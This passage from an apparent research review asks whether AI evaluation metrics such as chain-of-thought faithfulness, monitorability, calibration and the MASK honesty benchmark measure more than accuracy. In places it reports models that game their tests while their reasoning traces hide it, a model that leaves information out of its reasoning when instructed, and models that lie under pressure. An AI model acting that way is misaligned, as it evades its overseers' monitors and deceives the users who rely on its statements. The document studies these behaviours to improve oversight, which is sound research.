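How common those cases are limits how far the two scores can separate. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time:

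| Share of right answers with a flawed step | Correlation between validity and correctness |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.69 |
| 25% | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.30 |

Estimates of how many right answers have flawed reasoning depend on what counts as a flaw. The experts in *FaithCoT-Bench* rejected 23% of the traces with right answers, often for gaps or contradictions. Wu and colleagues report that requiring a process score of at least 0.60 filters out 21.2% of "lucky passes", which seems to mean that 21.2% of successful attempts scored below 0.60. The average process score for the 20 models is 0.59, so many of those successes may have been no worse than a typical attempt. Others were clearly lucky. One agent got a perfect task score but a process score of 0.38, after spending turns 5 to 12 on irrelevant searches.

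Two traces from Pathak and colleagues show how different these cases can be. In the first, DS-R1-1.5B must add 11 to the greatest common factor of 6432 and 132. It lists some factors, takes 4 as the greatest common one, and gets 15. It then expresses doubt, works out the prime factors, gets 12 + 11 = 23, and repeats the check by other methods. The judge gave the trace 2 out of 5 on every dimension. A contradiction classifier would probably mark it down too, as would TRACE, which penalises hesitation. But the model corrected its own mistake and ended with a sound argument.

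In the second trace, Phi-4-Reasoning has to derive a formula in statistical physics and pick it from four options. It writes "Step 1" and "Step 2" with no derivation after them, names the correct option, and keeps repeating it. The judge gave this trace 2 for faithfulness, 2 for utility, 2 for coherence and 3 for factuality. These are almost the same marks as the first trace got, even though a student could follow that one to the right answer and learn why 4 was wrong.

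## Can the reasoning trace change while accuracy stays the same?

Researchers have raised or lowered the scores of a model's reasoning traces by changing how they train it, with little change in accuracy. The scores must therefore measure something besides accuracy. In some of these experiments, the traces also changed in length, which could explain part of the change in scores. One experiment's table of scores gives no accuracy figures for the models it compares.

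### What a matched comparison rules out

Unlike a correlation across models, a matched-capability comparison holds accuracy roughly constant while the traces may differ. The cleanest version changes one part of a single model's training. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time before and after the change, but its faithfulness score rises from 40 to 60. If the score depended only on accuracy, it would not have changed.

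Equal accuracy is hard to establish. With 200 questions and accuracy near 70%, a gap of up to about nine points between two models could be chance, so models with "no significant difference" in accuracy may still differ. Two models that both get 99% on an easy test may also differ a lot on a hard one.

Even when accuracy stays fixed, the trace may change only in style or length. A longer trace gives a monitor more text in which to find evidence, and a judge may score long, tidy traces higher. Researchers can check this by training a second copy of the model only to write longer traces and seeing whether its score rises as much.

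### Rewarding only the answer

Many reasoning models go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) tracked two properties of traces during this training, using measures that do not include accuracy.

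The first, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), is a finer version of Lanham and colleagues' test that cuts traces short. Yu and colleagues cut the trace after every token and record the probability *p*ₖ that the model then gives to its own final answer. They compare this with *p*, the probability after the full trace:

CIR = average over all cut-off points of JS(*p*ₖ, *p*)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two probabilities are equal and at most 1 when calculated with base-2 logarithms. Suppose a model solving the pens problem gives 69 a probability of 0.1 in the first half of its trace and 0.9 in the second. The divergence is 0.53 in the first half and 0 in the second, so CIR is 0.27. If the probability had been 0.9 throughout, CIR would be 0.

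The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests what a reader can get from the trace. Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the trace and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. The trace passes if GPT-4o-mini reaches the same answer both times. "7 × 12 = 84, then subtract 15" should pass, but "Find the total, then subtract the pens given away" probably won't, because the numbers are only in the question.

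Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 40 kinds of puzzle, with 20,000 examples of each. Accuracy generally improved, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. By the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so the model had more or less settled on its answer before writing anything. In an extreme case, the trace of another small model, Llama 3.2-3B, on a number puzzle called futoshiki shrank to the words "reasoning process here", which the model had copied from the template in its instructions.

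A low CIR could mean that the measure is faulty, since a model that can answer unaided always looks as if it ignores its trace. Yu and colleagues checked this by retraining the model on the same tasks without traces. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model did about five points better without traces, while on the other tasks it did 18 points better with them. The low scores therefore seem to have been correct, since the traces weren't helping on those tasks.

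Across tasks, the gain in accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.17 with the change in CIR and 0.57 with the change in SR. SR mostly rose on tasks where accuracy had risen by more than 50 points, and fell on 63% of the others. The correlations also differed between models. For a version with 1.5 billion parameters, they were 0.59 for CIR and 0.45 for SR. For one with 7 billion, they were 0.22 and 0.17, neither distinguishable from zero.

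### Rewarding the trace as well

CIR and accuracy can move in opposite directions, so CIR doesn't just measure accuracy. In a second experiment, which fits this section's question more closely, Yu and colleagues added CIR or SR to the reward for a right answer. Both measures ended higher than in a model trained on answers alone, while final accuracy was about the same. They repeated the CIR training three more times and again found similar final accuracy, but didn't repeat the SR training because of the cost.

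Rewarding CIR generally raised SR as well, and rewarding SR generally raised CIR. This is more informative than a model improving on the measure it was trained on, which is expected. CIR depends on the model's own probabilities, while SR depends on what a separate model can work out from the text, so the joint improvement is some evidence of a shared property. Cronbach and Meehl judged coaching by whether it improved anything besides the coached score, and this result meets that standard.

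The main worry is that CIR and SR may reflect trace length, which correlated 0.7 with CIR and 0.59 with SR in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. This doesn't make the measures worthless, since a trace needs some length to contain a calculation. Yu and colleagues also found that the extra rewards made traces more likely to include concrete steps and explicit calculations, so the added text wasn't all padding. A model could raise SR by copying the question into its trace, but SR still improved when they removed every paraphrase of the question before scoring. Comparing traces of equal length would better test whether the measures capture more than length.

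Another of their experiments had larger effects but didn't hold accuracy fixed. They took eight tasks on which CIR and SR were both close to zero and first trained the model to imitate traces by OpenAI's o3-mini, without showing it the answers. After 64 examples and the usual reinforcement learning, CIR was about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and SR was about 0.65 instead of under 0.1. With more examples, accuracy also rose, from about 0.3 to between 0.5 and 0.63.

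### A fall of 10 to 14 points

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, cite a finding that looks like the ideal matched comparison: training on verifiable rewards lowers faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while maintaining accuracy. The finding comes from *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026), a benchmark of 7,186 problems in areas such as mathematics, code and law. Its test has three stages:

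1. The model solves a problem in the normal way.
2. The model starts again, but its trace now opens with a flawed argument for a different answer, which OpenAI's o3 wrote in advance. The model continues from there.
3. The model counts as faithful on that problem if both outputs are consistent and the flawed argument changed the conclusion of its trace or its answer. An output is consistent if each part agrees with the one before, or openly says what was wrong with it.

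Han and colleagues applied this to successive versions of two open models. Supervised fine-tuning, the middle stage, trains a model to reproduce example traces and answers.

| Training | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7% | – |
| Both | 46.3% | 50.9% |

Adding reinforcement learning after fine-tuning lowered the score by 13.7 points in one family and 10.5 in the other. Each figure is based on thousands of problems, so sampling error is small. Reinforcement learning alone barely changed MiMo's score, which suggests that the combination matters, but this is only one case.

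The claim that accuracy stayed the same has less support. Han and colleagues write in their abstract that faithfulness can fall "even when accuracy is maintained", but their table gives no accuracy for these versions. It shows only that the planted argument contradicted the model's own on a roughly steady share of problems. If accuracy rose, as this training is designed to achieve, then faithfulness and accuracy moved in opposite directions, so the faithfulness score still can't be a simple stand-in for accuracy. But the table doesn't establish that faithfulness fell at equal accuracy.

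The scoring rule may also penalise ability. Under the formula, a model that openly spots the planted mistake and returns to its first answer fails, because nothing changed. Han and colleagues include a self-correction among their examples of faithful responses, so they may not intend this. For the MiMo version with both kinds of training, 69% of failures were for no influence, against 38% for the version with reinforcement learning only. The two versions' scores also differed widely in mathematics, at 7% and 34% respectively. Part of the fall could therefore come from the model getting better at catching errors.

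Han and colleagues also report almost no correlation between accuracy and faithfulness across 12 open models (0.09, with an interval from −0.14 to 0.31). They first removed the average differences between models and between tasks, so the correlation measures whether a model is unusually faithful on the tasks where it is unusually accurate. It can't show whether more accurate models are more faithful overall, because that depends on the differences between models that were removed.

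### How many steps does the answer need?

Basu and Chakraborty's own measure, which needs no planted argument, combines necessity and sufficiency. To measure necessity, they delete one sentence of a trace at a time and count how often the answer changes. To measure sufficiency, they show the model each sentence alone and count how often it recovers the answer. The final score is necessity × (1 − sufficiency).

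On grade-school mathematics, removing a sentence from the reasoning trace changed the answer 87.5% of the time for o4-mini, 8.8% for GPT-5.4 and 4.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. Accuracy can't explain differences this large. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 92% of the questions correctly and Kimi-K2.5 answered 96%, but removing a sentence changed Gemini's answer 54% of the time and Kimi's 1% of the time.

Kimi's result also shows how hard necessity is to interpret. Kimi got only 2% of these questions right when asked to answer directly, so its accuracy clearly depends on having a trace, though not on any particular sentence in it. Basu and Chakraborty call this "scaffolding" and conclude that the content of the steps is arbitrary. But repetition would produce the same numbers, because if a trace works out 84 − 15 twice, deleting either calculation leaves the other.

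They reject this explanation, arguing that a necessity of 0.1%, GPT-5.4's figure for judging the sentiment of film reviews, would require at least 1,000 independent routes to the answer. But two complete routes are enough to reduce necessity to zero, since no single deletion can break both. Low necessity may therefore partly reflect style, with wordy models scoring worse than terse ones.

Basu and Chakraborty argue that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks causes high necessity, which seems to contradict the result they cite from Han and colleagues. The two studies used different measures, and Han and colleagues' comparison was better controlled. They compared versions of one model, whereas Basu and Chakraborty compared different products, such as o4-mini and GPT-5.4. Because Grok-4's developer hadn't disclosed its training method, Basu and Chakraborty also inferred from the behavior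 of its reasoning mode that it lacked this training, which makes their argument partly circular.

They did run two tests within one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, by changing the prompt. Telling it to explain why each step was necessary barely raised necessity, from 14.1% to 15.4%. Telling it to go through the sentiment cues in a review one by one raised necessity from 11.9% to 20.6%, but accuracy fell from 95% to 76%, so this test doesn't compare traces at equal accuracy either.

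### Monitorability during training

Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had noticed that monitorability often improves early in reinforcement learning, although nobody rewards it. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, examined when this happens. They mostly used hint tests, with a second model reading the trace to detect whether the hint had influenced the answer. Their score is:

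monitorability = share of influenced cases the monitor flags × share of uninfluenced cases it clears

A monitor that flags 80% of the first kind and clears 90% of the second scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags half of each kind at random scores 0.25.

Xiong and colleagues trained two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, on mathematics, code, science, instruction following, or mixtures of these. The effect on monitorability depended on the training data. Science training slightly lowered Qwen's monitorability, even on science questions. With the full mixture, monitorability peaked at 0.63 for Qwen and 0.50 for DeepSeek, compared with 0.54 and 0.42 without the instruction-following data. Training only on instruction following made the DeepSeek model considerably worse at its tasks, but Xiong and colleagues still count it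 as highly monitorable.

Across checkpoints saved during training, the correlation between monitorability and task performance was positive or negative depending on the model and domain. In mathematics, it was positive for DeepSeek and negative for Qwen. In code, it was positive for Qwen, while DeepSeek's correlations outside mathematics were often negative. Xiong and colleagues describe monitorability as orthogonal to capability. This claim is too strong for the data, because positive and negative correlations that cancel out are different from no relation. Like variants of one base model, checkpoints from one training run are also far from independent. The results still rule out a general rule that monitorability rises with capability.

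Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, who devised this score, had identified the length of a model's reasoning as important for monitorability. Xiong and colleagues varied length during training instead. They trained the DeepSeek model on the same mathematics problems with three different limits on the length of a response:

| Limit in tokens | Mathematics | Code | Science | General | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
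| 4,096 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| 6,144 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 8,192 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

Monitorability fell as the limit rose, while task performance improved slightly. This is close to a matched comparison, and it suggests that more room to write doesn't always help a monitor. However, it covers only one small model.

A higher monitorability score may not mean that the model relies more on its trace. As monitorability rose, the models attended more to the prompt, and the answer often attended less to the trace. Because the hint is in the prompt, a model that attends more to the prompt may mention the hint more often without relying more on its reasoning. Xiong and colleagues checked this by changing the conclusion at the end of a trace and seeing whether the answer followed. For Qwen, this measure rose and fell with monitorability on most tasks.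 For DeepSeek, the two agreed well in mathematics but inconsistently elsewhere.

### Does length explain better monitoring?

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) tried to raise monitorability and included the control for length. Their method samples several traces and outputs from the model for one prompt, then rewards each trace according to how much more probable it makes its own output than the other traces do on average. A trace carries information about the output if the output has a probability of 0.8 after that trace but an average of 0.2 across all the traces, and carries none if both figures are 0.8. A second term penalises changes in how the model turns a given trace into an output.

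The reward uses no monitor and no labels for unsafe behaviour, so a monitor's accuracy is a fair independent test. Anwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model separately on each of three sets of harmful requests. A monitor then read part of each trace and predicted whether the response would be safe. Balanced accuracy is the average of the monitor's success rates on safe and unsafe responses, so guessing gives 50%.

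| Benchmark | Training | Mean trace length | Unsafe responses | Monitor's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | None | 482 tokens | 25.7% | 63.8% |
| | Monitorability | 429 | 19.0% | 74.6% |
| | Length only | 499 | 27.5% | 58.6% |
| StrongREJECT | None | 487 | 31.1% | 68.1% |
| | Monitorability | 461 | 22.4% | 73.4% |
| | Length only | 500 | 36.9% | 64.7% |
| SORRY-Bench | None | 484 | 21.9% | 64.5% |
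| | Monitorability | 476 | 22.8% | 69.8% |
| | Length only | 500 | 21.8% | 61.4% |

SORRY-Bench is the closest match to a trace changing while accuracy stays the same. The model gave unsafe responses about as often as before training and its traces were about as long, but the monitor became five points more accurate. Rewarding length alone made monitoring worse on all three benchmarks. Traces were limited to 500 tokens, and most of the untrained model's traces probably ran close to that limit. On HarmBench, traces became noticeably shorter, so some of the gain there could come from more traces reaching a conclusion before the limit.

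Trace length doesn't explain the gains in a coding experiment either. Anwar and colleagues started from a model that often gamed its tests and whose traces rarely showed it. A monitor caught 1.4% of these cases before the new training and 37.4% afterwards, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. When a model was trained to write traces of the same length, the monitor caught 3.9% of cases. Accuracy did change in this experiment, as the share of genuinely correct programs rose from 11% to 49%. Without the penalty on changed behaviour, the monitor caught 54.5% of cases, but it raised false alarms on 20% of honest programs, and only 21% of programs were correct.

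Anwar and colleagues report that their training preserved or improved the accuracy of the larger GPT-OSS-120B on two standard benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and the AIME mathematics competition.

They also tested whether the traces had more influence on the output. Influence rose in the coding experiment but not on the safety benchmarks, where monitoring still improved, partly because fewer traces contained a plan to comply with a harmful request but were followed by a safe response. Monitorability can therefore improve without causal faithfulness improving, which is a reason to report them separately.

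### Can legibility and coverage rank models near the top?

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind, uses a less demanding method, in which a language model grades each trace from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage. Legibility is whether the person who asked the question could follow the trace. Coverage is whether the trace contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the answer. If someone asks in English for the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4, a complete derivation in German gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage, while "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" gets 4 for legibility and 2 for coverage.

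Only traces that end in a correct answer are graded, on questions hard enough to require reasoning. Wrong answers often come with confused traces, so including them would mix the model's general ability into the score. With this filter, accuracy is not part of the score's formula, but a stronger model is graded on a different and probably harder set of questions.

The scores below are percentages of the maximum. In each cell, the first score is from Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader and the second is from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

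| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 / 99.7 | 99.4 / 99.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 / 99.9 | 97.9 / 98.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.7 / 99.6 | 96.7 / 96.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 / 97.8 | 98.1 / 97.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.3 / 93.6 | 95.3 / 94.0 |

Emmons and colleagues call the differences mostly negligible, but some are larger than the reported error, and the two graders rank the models almost identically, swapping only DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on coverage. Qwen falls short of a perfect coverage score by nearly eight times as many points as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The scores are therefore useful for identifying the weakest of the five models, but they are little use for comparing the leading ones, particularly on legibility, where three models are within a quarter of a point of one another. Switching graders lowered Qwen's legibility score by 3.7 points, more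 than the gap between the best and worst models under the first grader. Both graders are Gemini models, so their agreement is a weak check on the rankings.

The same scales work better for following one model through training, which is what Emmons and colleagues designed them for. Anwar and colleagues rewarded GPT-OSS-120B for shorter traces and had another model grade the results on both scales. The combined score on the GPQA-Diamond science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4, a drop of nearly eight percentage points. This is about twice the gap in coverage between the best and worst models in the table. Their monitorability training then recovered 56% of the loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in tokens. In this experiment, unlike the others, rewarding length alone was competitive with their method. Coverage depends on whether the trace includes the steps, and longer traces usually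 include more of them.

A high score also reflects only how a model writes when nobody has asked it to hide anything. According to Anwar and colleagues' summary of Google DeepMind's 2026 findings, Gemini 4 Argon generally writes out its reasoning but can leave information out when instructed to.

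## How can a metric be designed so that it does not reduce to accuracy?

A metric can reward right answers through its formula, its choice of questions or the judge that grades the responses. A designer can prevent each of these, but most of the fixes create a new way for a useless model to score well. For example, a model can avoid a penalty for guessing by refusing every question, or a penalty for contradicting its beliefs by having no stable ones.

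### Choose a formula without accuracy in it

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 answers that it gives with 70% confidence, about 70 should be correct. One common score for this is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (confidence − result)²

The result is coded as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower scores are better. Suppose two models are perfectly calibrated. One is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence, while the other is right 60% of the time and always states 60%.

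0.9 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.1 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.09

0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.24

The second model looks much worse, although its confidence is just as accurate a guide to how often it is right. To see why, group the answers by stated confidence *c* and let *p* be the share of each group that is right. The Brier score then splits into two terms:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *c*)² + average of *p*(1 − *p*)

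The first term is the calibration error, squared. The second, called refinement, shrinks as a model becomes very accurate, whatever confidence it states.

| Invented model | Share right | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always states 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Always states 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Always states 100% | 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
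| States 90% on half its answers and 30% on the rest, correctly in both cases | 60% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The third model is overconfident, but it still beats the perfectly calibrated model in the second row.

Ren and colleagues found the same thing in real models in their safetywashing study. Among chat models answering MMLU questions, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.955. The root mean square (RMS) calibration error, which is the square root of the first term alone, correlated at only 0.201. For image classifiers, the correlations were 0.985 and 0.152. With 26 chat models, the interval around 0.201 runs from about −0.20 to 0.55, so a moderate correlation remains possible. Ren and colleagues still consider the Brier score usable for comparing calibration methods on a single model, where it may isolate calibration.

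Dropping the refinement term hides a difference between the models in the second and fourth rows. Both are right 60% of the time and have zero calibration error, but only the fourth model's confidence scores help a user decide which answers to check. A model could get a near-perfect calibration error by learning its average accuracy and giving that number as its confidence every time. A designer can catch this by also reporting how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Measured by AUC, the second model scores 0.5, which is no better than chance, and the fourth scores 0.81.

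### Measure belief separately from statement

Marking answers right or wrong can't distinguish a model that lies from one that is mistaken. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, make the distinction by first finding out what the model believes. Their definition of a lie is a statement that contradicts the speaker's belief, made with the intent that someone accept it as true. MASK has 1,500 scenarios, each built around a proposition with a known answer, and works like this:

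1. Researchers ask the model a neutral question about the proposition three times. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two related questions. If the answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief. Otherwise the model has no belief.
2. The model gets a prompt that pressures it to say something false, such as a request to continue a misleading draft.
3. A second language model extracts what each response claims about the proposition, and a program compares the claims.

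One example of a belief question on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard is whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths. Suppose the pressure prompt is a request for an advertisement for the zoo.

| Belief when asked neutrally | Claim in the advertisement | Accuracy | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mammoths | No mammoths | Right | Honest |
| No mammoths | Mammoths | Right | Lie |
| Mammoths | Mammoths | Wrong | Honest |
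| Mammoths | No mammoths | Wrong | Lie |
| Answers vary | Either | No belief | Not a lie |

Accuracy is whether a model's belief is true, and honesty is whether its claim matches that belief. The model in the fourth row lies because its claim contradicts its belief, even though the claim happens to be true.

The honesty score is 1 minus the share of scenarios in which the model lies. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but also to lie more often. Training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with the honesty score.

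Part of the explanation is in the last row of the table. Small models often give inconsistent answers, so they have fewer beliefs to contradict. Llama 3.2 1B lied in only 13% of scenarios, the lowest rate of the 32 models with published scores. But it was openly honest in only 14%, and in the remaining 73% it evaded the question or had no stable belief. When Ren, Agarwal and colleagues excluded the cases with no belief, the correlation with compute weakened. It disappeared in a stricter version that runs each pressure prompt ten times and counts even one lie as a failure.

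In the published scores, the lying rate correlates 0.70 with accuracy across all 32 models, but weak models seem to account for much of that correlation. Among the 21 models with accuracy above 60%, the correlation is −0.13, with an interval from about −0.53 to 0.32. Whether a fairly capable model lies under pressure seems to have little to do with how much it knows.

Later users of MASK have tried to deal with evasion and missing beliefs, sometimes in different ways. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) adds a normalised score that counts only cases where the model's knowledge is identifiable. On this score, gpt-oss-120b is honest 88.3% of the time, against around 45% for the coding model the report assesses, and the report describes the other models as comparable to the coding model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) changes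 the internal activations of Llama-3.3-70B and raises its honesty score from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. The paper describes this score as the share of honest answers, but in the original MASK data the same model was openly honest in 24.7% of scenarios and avoided lying in 55.1%. The 53.6% therefore probably includes evasions, and some of the improvement could be due to increased evasion.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind make a more basic criticism in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They doubt that models take MASK's scenarios seriously. In one, the model is a secret service agent who knows about a security breach, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its rigid posture, then assured the President that everything was secure. MASK would count this as dishonest, but the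 model may have been playing a role, like an actor on stage, rather than lying.

Smith and colleagues also asked several Google models whether MASK's prompts looked like prompts from real use. Larger and newer models mostly answered no, though the question itself may have prompted that answer. MASK's formula excludes accuracy, but its scores could still depend on capability through the scenarios. If stronger models more often recognise that the scenarios are fictional and play along, their lying rate will rise with capability even if they are no more willing to deceive a real user.

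### Condition on the outcome

Another way to remove accuracy is to look only at the questions a model failed to answer correctly. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, gave models 6,000 difficult factual questions and told them that it was better to abstain than to be wrong. A grader sorted the responses into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. The hallucination rate is:

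incorrect / (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted)

We can define a model's guessing rate as how often it gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were both 39% accurate, but Grok 4's guessing rate was 64% and GPT-5's was 81%.

Recent models also show that guessing rate and accuracy can change independently. GPT-6 Astra guessed on 51% of the questions it couldn't answer, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that accuracy didn't fall as a result. On the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model at 79%. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, is 67. It therefore answered 12% of the questions incorrectly, which is roughly 57% of the 21% it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the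 lowest guessing rates, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%.

A model can get a guessing rate of zero by always abstaining. The net score doesn't fully solve this, as Jackson and colleagues note that such a model would score 0, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models they tested. The net score also depends on accuracy. If two models both guess on half the questions they can't answer, but one is 80% accurate and the other 40%, their net scores are 70 and 10 (ignoring partial answers). It is better to report the guessing rate and accuracy side by side, much as refusal rates should be reported with over-refusal rates. Artificial Analysis (2026) now weights the two separately in its overall index of model ability.

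A less obvious problem with the guessing rate is that it measures each model on a different set of questions, the ones that model can't answer. Suppose two models both guess on 60% of the hard questions they can't answer and 20% of the easy ones.

| Invented model | Hard questions missed | Easy questions missed | Guesses | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 10 | 0 | 6 | 60% |
| Weaker | 10 | 40 | 6 + 8 = 14 | 28% |

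The weaker model appears half as likely to guess, but only because it misses so many easy questions. A similar effect may explain the difference between the rates for Fable 5.2 and LFM3-1.7B, since the questions Fable still misses are probably harder than average. The rate can also change even if the model stays the same. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores.

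Comparing models on the same questions keeps a metric from reducing to accuracy. On the ten hard questions that both invented models miss, they guess at the same rate, 60%. Using only questions that both models miss discards a lot of data. Any comparison with Fable 5.2 can use at most the 21% of questions that Fable misses, and these may not resemble what users ask. To use the remaining questions, researchers can compare models separately at each level of difficulty. Hint tests also need to compare models on the same questions, because a model's faithfulness score covers only the questions on which a hint changed its answer.

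### Use tasks that need the trace, in matched pairs

A test of reasoning traces needs questions that the model can't answer without a trace. Nwadike and colleagues give two examples of "reasoning" questions that fail this standard. One, from MMLU, asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof, which a model has to recall rather than work out. The other asks where Sammy might go if he wanted to go where the people were. A model can answer it just by associating "people" with the option "populated areas".

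Training can make a reasoning question answerable without reasoning. In one example, a model that has seen three school mathematics problems may have to reason through the fourth, while a model that has seen 10,000 may solve the next one by recognising the pattern. One remedy is to replace a fixed set of questions with many controlled variants.

The most direct check is to run each question with and without a trace and keep those that models usually get right only with one. The question about 7 boxes of pens would be dropped, because current models can do the sum without a trace. Researchers should pick the questions using different models from the ones they want to compare. If the questions for each model depend on its own failures, the models again take different tests. Researchers will also need to replace the questions as models improve.

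Testing a model on paired versions of a problem largely cancels out differences in difficulty, because the two versions are about equally hard. For example, changing the 7 boxes to 8 raises the correct answer from 69 to 81. If a model writes "7 × 12 = 84" for both versions but answers 69 and then 81, the second answer didn't come from the written step. To keep accuracy out of the score, the grader should check only that the answer follows from the steps. The trace "8 × 12 = 86. 86 − 15 = 71." passes this check despite its wrong multiplication.

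A model could still pass by working out 81 directly and writing steps to match. Pairs catch traces that disagree with the answer, but showing that the answer depended on the trace still requires altering a step and rerunning the model.

Paired versions of a scenario would also help measure honesty. Smith and colleagues compare the problem to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may intend to mislead its owner, or may have learned only that whining opens doors. Checking whether it gives up when the owner is clearly sceptical would help distinguish the two. In a second version of the secret service scenario, the President could already know about the breach. A model that denies the breach just as often in that version is probably role-playing, since it has nobody to deceive.

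A new version might also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to talk Gemini out of the claim, and they think the prompt had changed its belief. With MASK's characters, telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always worked. Researchers therefore have to check what the model believes under each version before interpreting a difference between them.

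### Hide the answer from the judge

Suppose a judge gives one extra mark to any trace with a right answer. Two models write equally good steps, worth 3 marks out of 5, but one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%. Their average marks are:

3 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.9

3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.6

The whole gap comes from accuracy. In general it equals the size of the bonus multiplied by the difference in accuracy.

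Blinding the judge means withholding the answer key and cutting the trace before it states a conclusion. This works only in part, because any competent judge will work out that the answer to the pens question is 69. On a question the judge can't solve, it may be unable to notice an error without the key, so blinding could make the marks fairer but less sensitive to errors.

A designer can measure this trade-off by running the judge on the same traces with and without the answer key. If traces with right answers score 1.5 marks higher than traces with wrong answers when the judge has the key, and 0.7 marks higher when it doesn't, the key accounts for 0.8 marks of the difference. Some of those 0.8 marks may reflect errors that the blinded judge missed. Planting known errors in some traces and counting how many the blinded judge catches would show how much sensitivity it has lost.

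Giving the judge less to decide also helps. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues first considered asking a judge directly whether a model's statement matched its belief, but found this unreliable. Their judge now only extracts claims and does not decide what counts as a lie. They checked the procedure against 150 examples they had labelled by hand, and the final verdicts agreed with their labels 86.4% of the time, which leaves about one in seven wrong or debatable.

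Whichever judge a metric uses, it also needs a second scoring method that works differently. Desai and colleagues found that the scoring format can affect correlations between benchmarks more than the concept the benchmarks share, so agreement between two language model judges is weak support for a metric. Agreement between a judge and an experiment that alters the reasoning trace is much stronger support.

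### What to report for a new metric

Five results would let a reader decide whether a metric measures something besides accuracy:

1. **Reliability.** How far do scores change with a new run, a new set of questions and a new judge?
2. **Agreement with a second method.** Does a different way of measuring the same property rank models similarly?
3. **Correlation with capability, and its interval.** Which models does it cover, and how many are related?
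4. **A matched-capability comparison.** Do models or training conditions with equal accuracy get different scores?
5. **Prediction beyond accuracy.** Does the metric help to predict an outcome that people care about, once accuracy or a capability score is already in the prediction?

The third result depends heavily on the sample. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026), a test of scientific ideas, reports a correlation of 0.70 between static scores and gains among 28 open models. Adding 30 models reduced it to 0.31, and adding five of the newest and strongest reduced it to 0.18. To compute the confidence interval, Desai and colleagues resample whole families of models instead of single models, because related models aren't independent. Researchers could compare a new metric with their released data on 53 models.

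MASK is a good metric to check against this list because the MASK paper and other publications together report results on every item, though the evidence for some items is limited.

Its scores are stable when researchers rerun the test. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, they range from about 42 to 96, with margins of error between 0.4 and 5 points. The smallest margins must cover only the variation between repeated runs, because a score of 96% on 500 scenarios would have a margin of about 1.7 points from the choice of scenarios alone. It is unknown how much the scores would change with a different judge.

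Two other methods give MASK moderate support. After GPT-4o responded under pressure, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues took it out of its role and asked whether it had lied. Its replies matched MASK's labels in 83.6% of the clearly honest or dishonest cases. They also estimated how strongly each model favors honesty from its choices between outcomes, such as returning a lost wallet or falsifying a financial report. Models with higher estimates lied less, with a correlation of −0.52 when cases without a belief were included.

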